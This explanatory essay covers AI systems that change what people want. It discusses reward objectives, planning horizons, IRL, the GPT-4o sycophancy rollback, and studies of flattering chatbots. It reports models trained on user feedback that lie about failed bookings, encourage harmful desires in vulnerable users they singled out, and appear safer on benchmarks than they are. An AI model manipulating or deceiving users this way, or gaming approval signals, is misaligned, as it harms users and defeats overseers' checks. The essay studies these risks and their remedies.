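In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Over three steps the total is 100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings keeps showing them. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

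### Eight answers to whose wants count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows each applied to yard one, assuming c would stay at 5 if the robot did nothing.

| Objective | Whose wants it uses | Plan in yard one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | message, then bed | Rewards influence that makes people easier to satisfy |
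| Final reward | The person's at the end | message, then bed | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | path | Locks in old wants |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the agent | path | Gives up on helping people improve their wants |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | path | May allow little besides doing nothing |
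| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | none | Can't plan, and may still influence |
| Privileged reward | Those that someone has judged to be correct | depends on the judgment | Someone has to make that judgment |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | path | May allow only inaction |

The myopic robot has no plan because every opening move carries a penalty of 1, so it has no reason to send the message or set off for the door.

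An agent that serves a person's initial wants gains nothing by changing them directly, but it can still steer the person by keeping those wants from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Learning the reward again later may not help, because by then Bob will still want conspiracy theories.

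This objective can also push people away from what they initially wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. If staying at home is worth 0, the path passes this test, because it is worth 2 whether c is 5 or 0. Sending the message and crossing the bed fails, because the original owner rates it at −5. With Bob, only inaction passes. The objective would also rule out a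 useful tutor or therapist if even one of a person's possible selves objected to the change.

### How far ahead the agent plans

Suppose the message took 10 steps instead of one. The first delivery would then score 10 − 14 = −4, compared with 2 for the path, so a robot that planned one delivery at a time would never send it. Each later delivery across the bed would score 6. Over three deliveries, sending the message would total −4 + 6 + 6 = 8, compared with 6 for the path, so a robot that planned three deliveries ahead would send it.

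Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible reward functions and an agent that can irreversibly switch the person from one to the other. If the agent can earn a higher average real-time reward after the switch than it ever could without switching, a long enough planning horizon always gives it an incentive to influence the person. A longer horizon also makes new kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps.

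No single horizon removes every incentive, and shortening the horizon can create other ones. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks one step ahead will always choose it, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Demonstrations that record the agent's own effect

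Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has a similar problem. Suppose an engineer records the owner's walks after the robot has sent its message. With c at 0 and β at 0.366, the owner takes the path on only 19% of walks. IRL correctly infers that c is 0, and its predictions for yards two and three will also be right. None of the checks for a wrong human model will detect a problem, because the model accurately describes the owner as they are now, but it can't show that the robot caused the change.

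Mixing old and new walks is no better. If half the walks come from before the message and half from after, the owner takes the path on 54% of them and the fitted c is about 2.2, which doesn't match how the owner felt at either time. The engineer needs to know when each walk took place and what the robot had done by then.

The recorded Google Maps trips probably have this problem, since the app was already suggesting routes.

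Even asking people what they want can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are the same. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model also shifted people's reported priorities towards personal concerns, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the study's scale compared with non-interactive AI. The shift had receded by the next task, but a system that learns a person's values by chatting with them would measure those values while the effect was strongest.

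A July 2026 version of *Constructive Alignment* describes IRL as favouring the early preferences that people reveal in demonstrations. This description is accurate only if people give the demonstrations before the agent has affected them.

### Training on simulated approval

Language models give the clearest evidence that these incentives matter in practice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on the ratings.

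| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | To lie about the booking or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user's good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

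The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. The advice setting is closest to the message in yard one, because the users were undecided and the model greatly increased the share who went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly flattered users' existing wants and opinions, and in the booking setting it hid a failure from users.

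Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. These users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An engineer who looked only at average behaviour would probably see nothing wrong.

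The obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to notice.

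Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the problem either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The study shows what training can do with such ratings, but its users were simulated, so it doesn't show how many real people would give them. It also doesn't test the theory about long horizons, because most of the training looked only one or two turns ahead, and attempts at up to ten turns were too unstable to produce more harm.

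### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

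The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release also depended heavily on approval. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures approval can't be an independent check on a model trained to win approval. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems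 with a model's behaviour, even when such trials look good.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to resent, but it would help less with influence that leaves people permanently satisfied.

### Effects on real users

A flattering model can change what its users intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a flattering or a non-flattering model. The flattering model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. After eight turns, its users rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or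 otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

The 2025 preprint of the study reports that they also rated its responses 9% higher in quality. Training on those ratings would reinforce the behaviour that had changed people's judgment. The experiment measured intentions straight after the chat, so it doesn't show how many people actually failed to apologise.

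Other 2026 studies suggest that using AI can also affect how people feel about turning to other people. In experiments for *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show a lasting change. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, based on a study that included 12 sessions over three weeks. But simply using a chatbot can also make people feel closer to it, as participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) did over successive sessions in every condition.

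Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use by having an automatic system check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Users often asked for this kind of help, such as a verdict on their partner or a message to send word for word.

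In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and showed signs of regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only once the user has noticed it, because someone whose beliefs have changed rates the conversation by the new beliefs.

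Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts human ratings and serves as a reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering responses and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each. Picking from more responses barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so this reward neither noticeably encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour. The researchers saw only single conversations with one company's assistant, and could rarely tell what users did afterwards.

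### Proposed remedies

Judging an agent by people's original preferences removes the reward for sending the message, but people also change for their own reasons. Suppose the owner gives up gardening and c falls to 0 without any message. A robot that still assumes c = 5 keeps to the path, and the owner loses 4 on every delivery. In simulations of a population, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds that tying AI systems more strongly to people's past preferences makes people worse off. It suggests updating the system's model of the user quickly, which may offset some of the loss. But a robot that anticipates a quick update again has a reason to send the message.

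Judging by counterfactual wants, the ones the person would have had without the agent, allows for natural change. The short route would go to the owner who gave up gardening but not to the one who got the message. But *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a post about an AI told to satisfy human preferences, points out that it isn't clear how to define counterfactual wants. If someone has used an assistant every day for years, it is hard even to say what "without the agent" means.

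The same post considers testing for manipulation by changing how many points an AI earns for each goal a person might agree to. An AI that can influence people will steer them towards whichever goal scores highest, so what they end up wanting will change with the scoring. If it can't influence them, the scoring will make no difference. The test fails if the AI makes people willing to agree to anything it suggests. That would be useful to the AI under almost any scoring, so changing the points wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

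A short horizon would stop the robot from sending the 10-step message. But Williams's models learned to manipulate users while training on only one or two turns, so a short horizon is weak protection when influence is rewarded immediately.

An engineer could also penalise the agent for any change it causes in what people want. For a single delivery, the message earns 3 more than the path and moves c by 5, so a penalty above 0.6 per unit of change would deter the robot from sending it. Over 100 deliveries, the message earns 399 more, and a one-off penalty would have to be about 80 per unit. A penalty that large would also stop the robot from telling the owner that frost had killed the flowers. The engineer also has to estimate how c would have changed anyway.

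Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should govern influence rather than try to eliminate it. They would check, among other things, that changes in people's values rest on good information and that people endorse them on reflection. The frost message would pass these checks, and the lie about plastic flowers would fail. Endorsement alone is a weak test, though, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what happened to him.

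It may help to ask people beforehand which changes they would accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that a reward function can evaluate a change from one set of wants to another. An owner could then tell the robot to pass on any news about the flowers but never to try to make the owner care less about them. This protects the owner only from the kinds of influence they thought to mention, and they may later regret the instruction.
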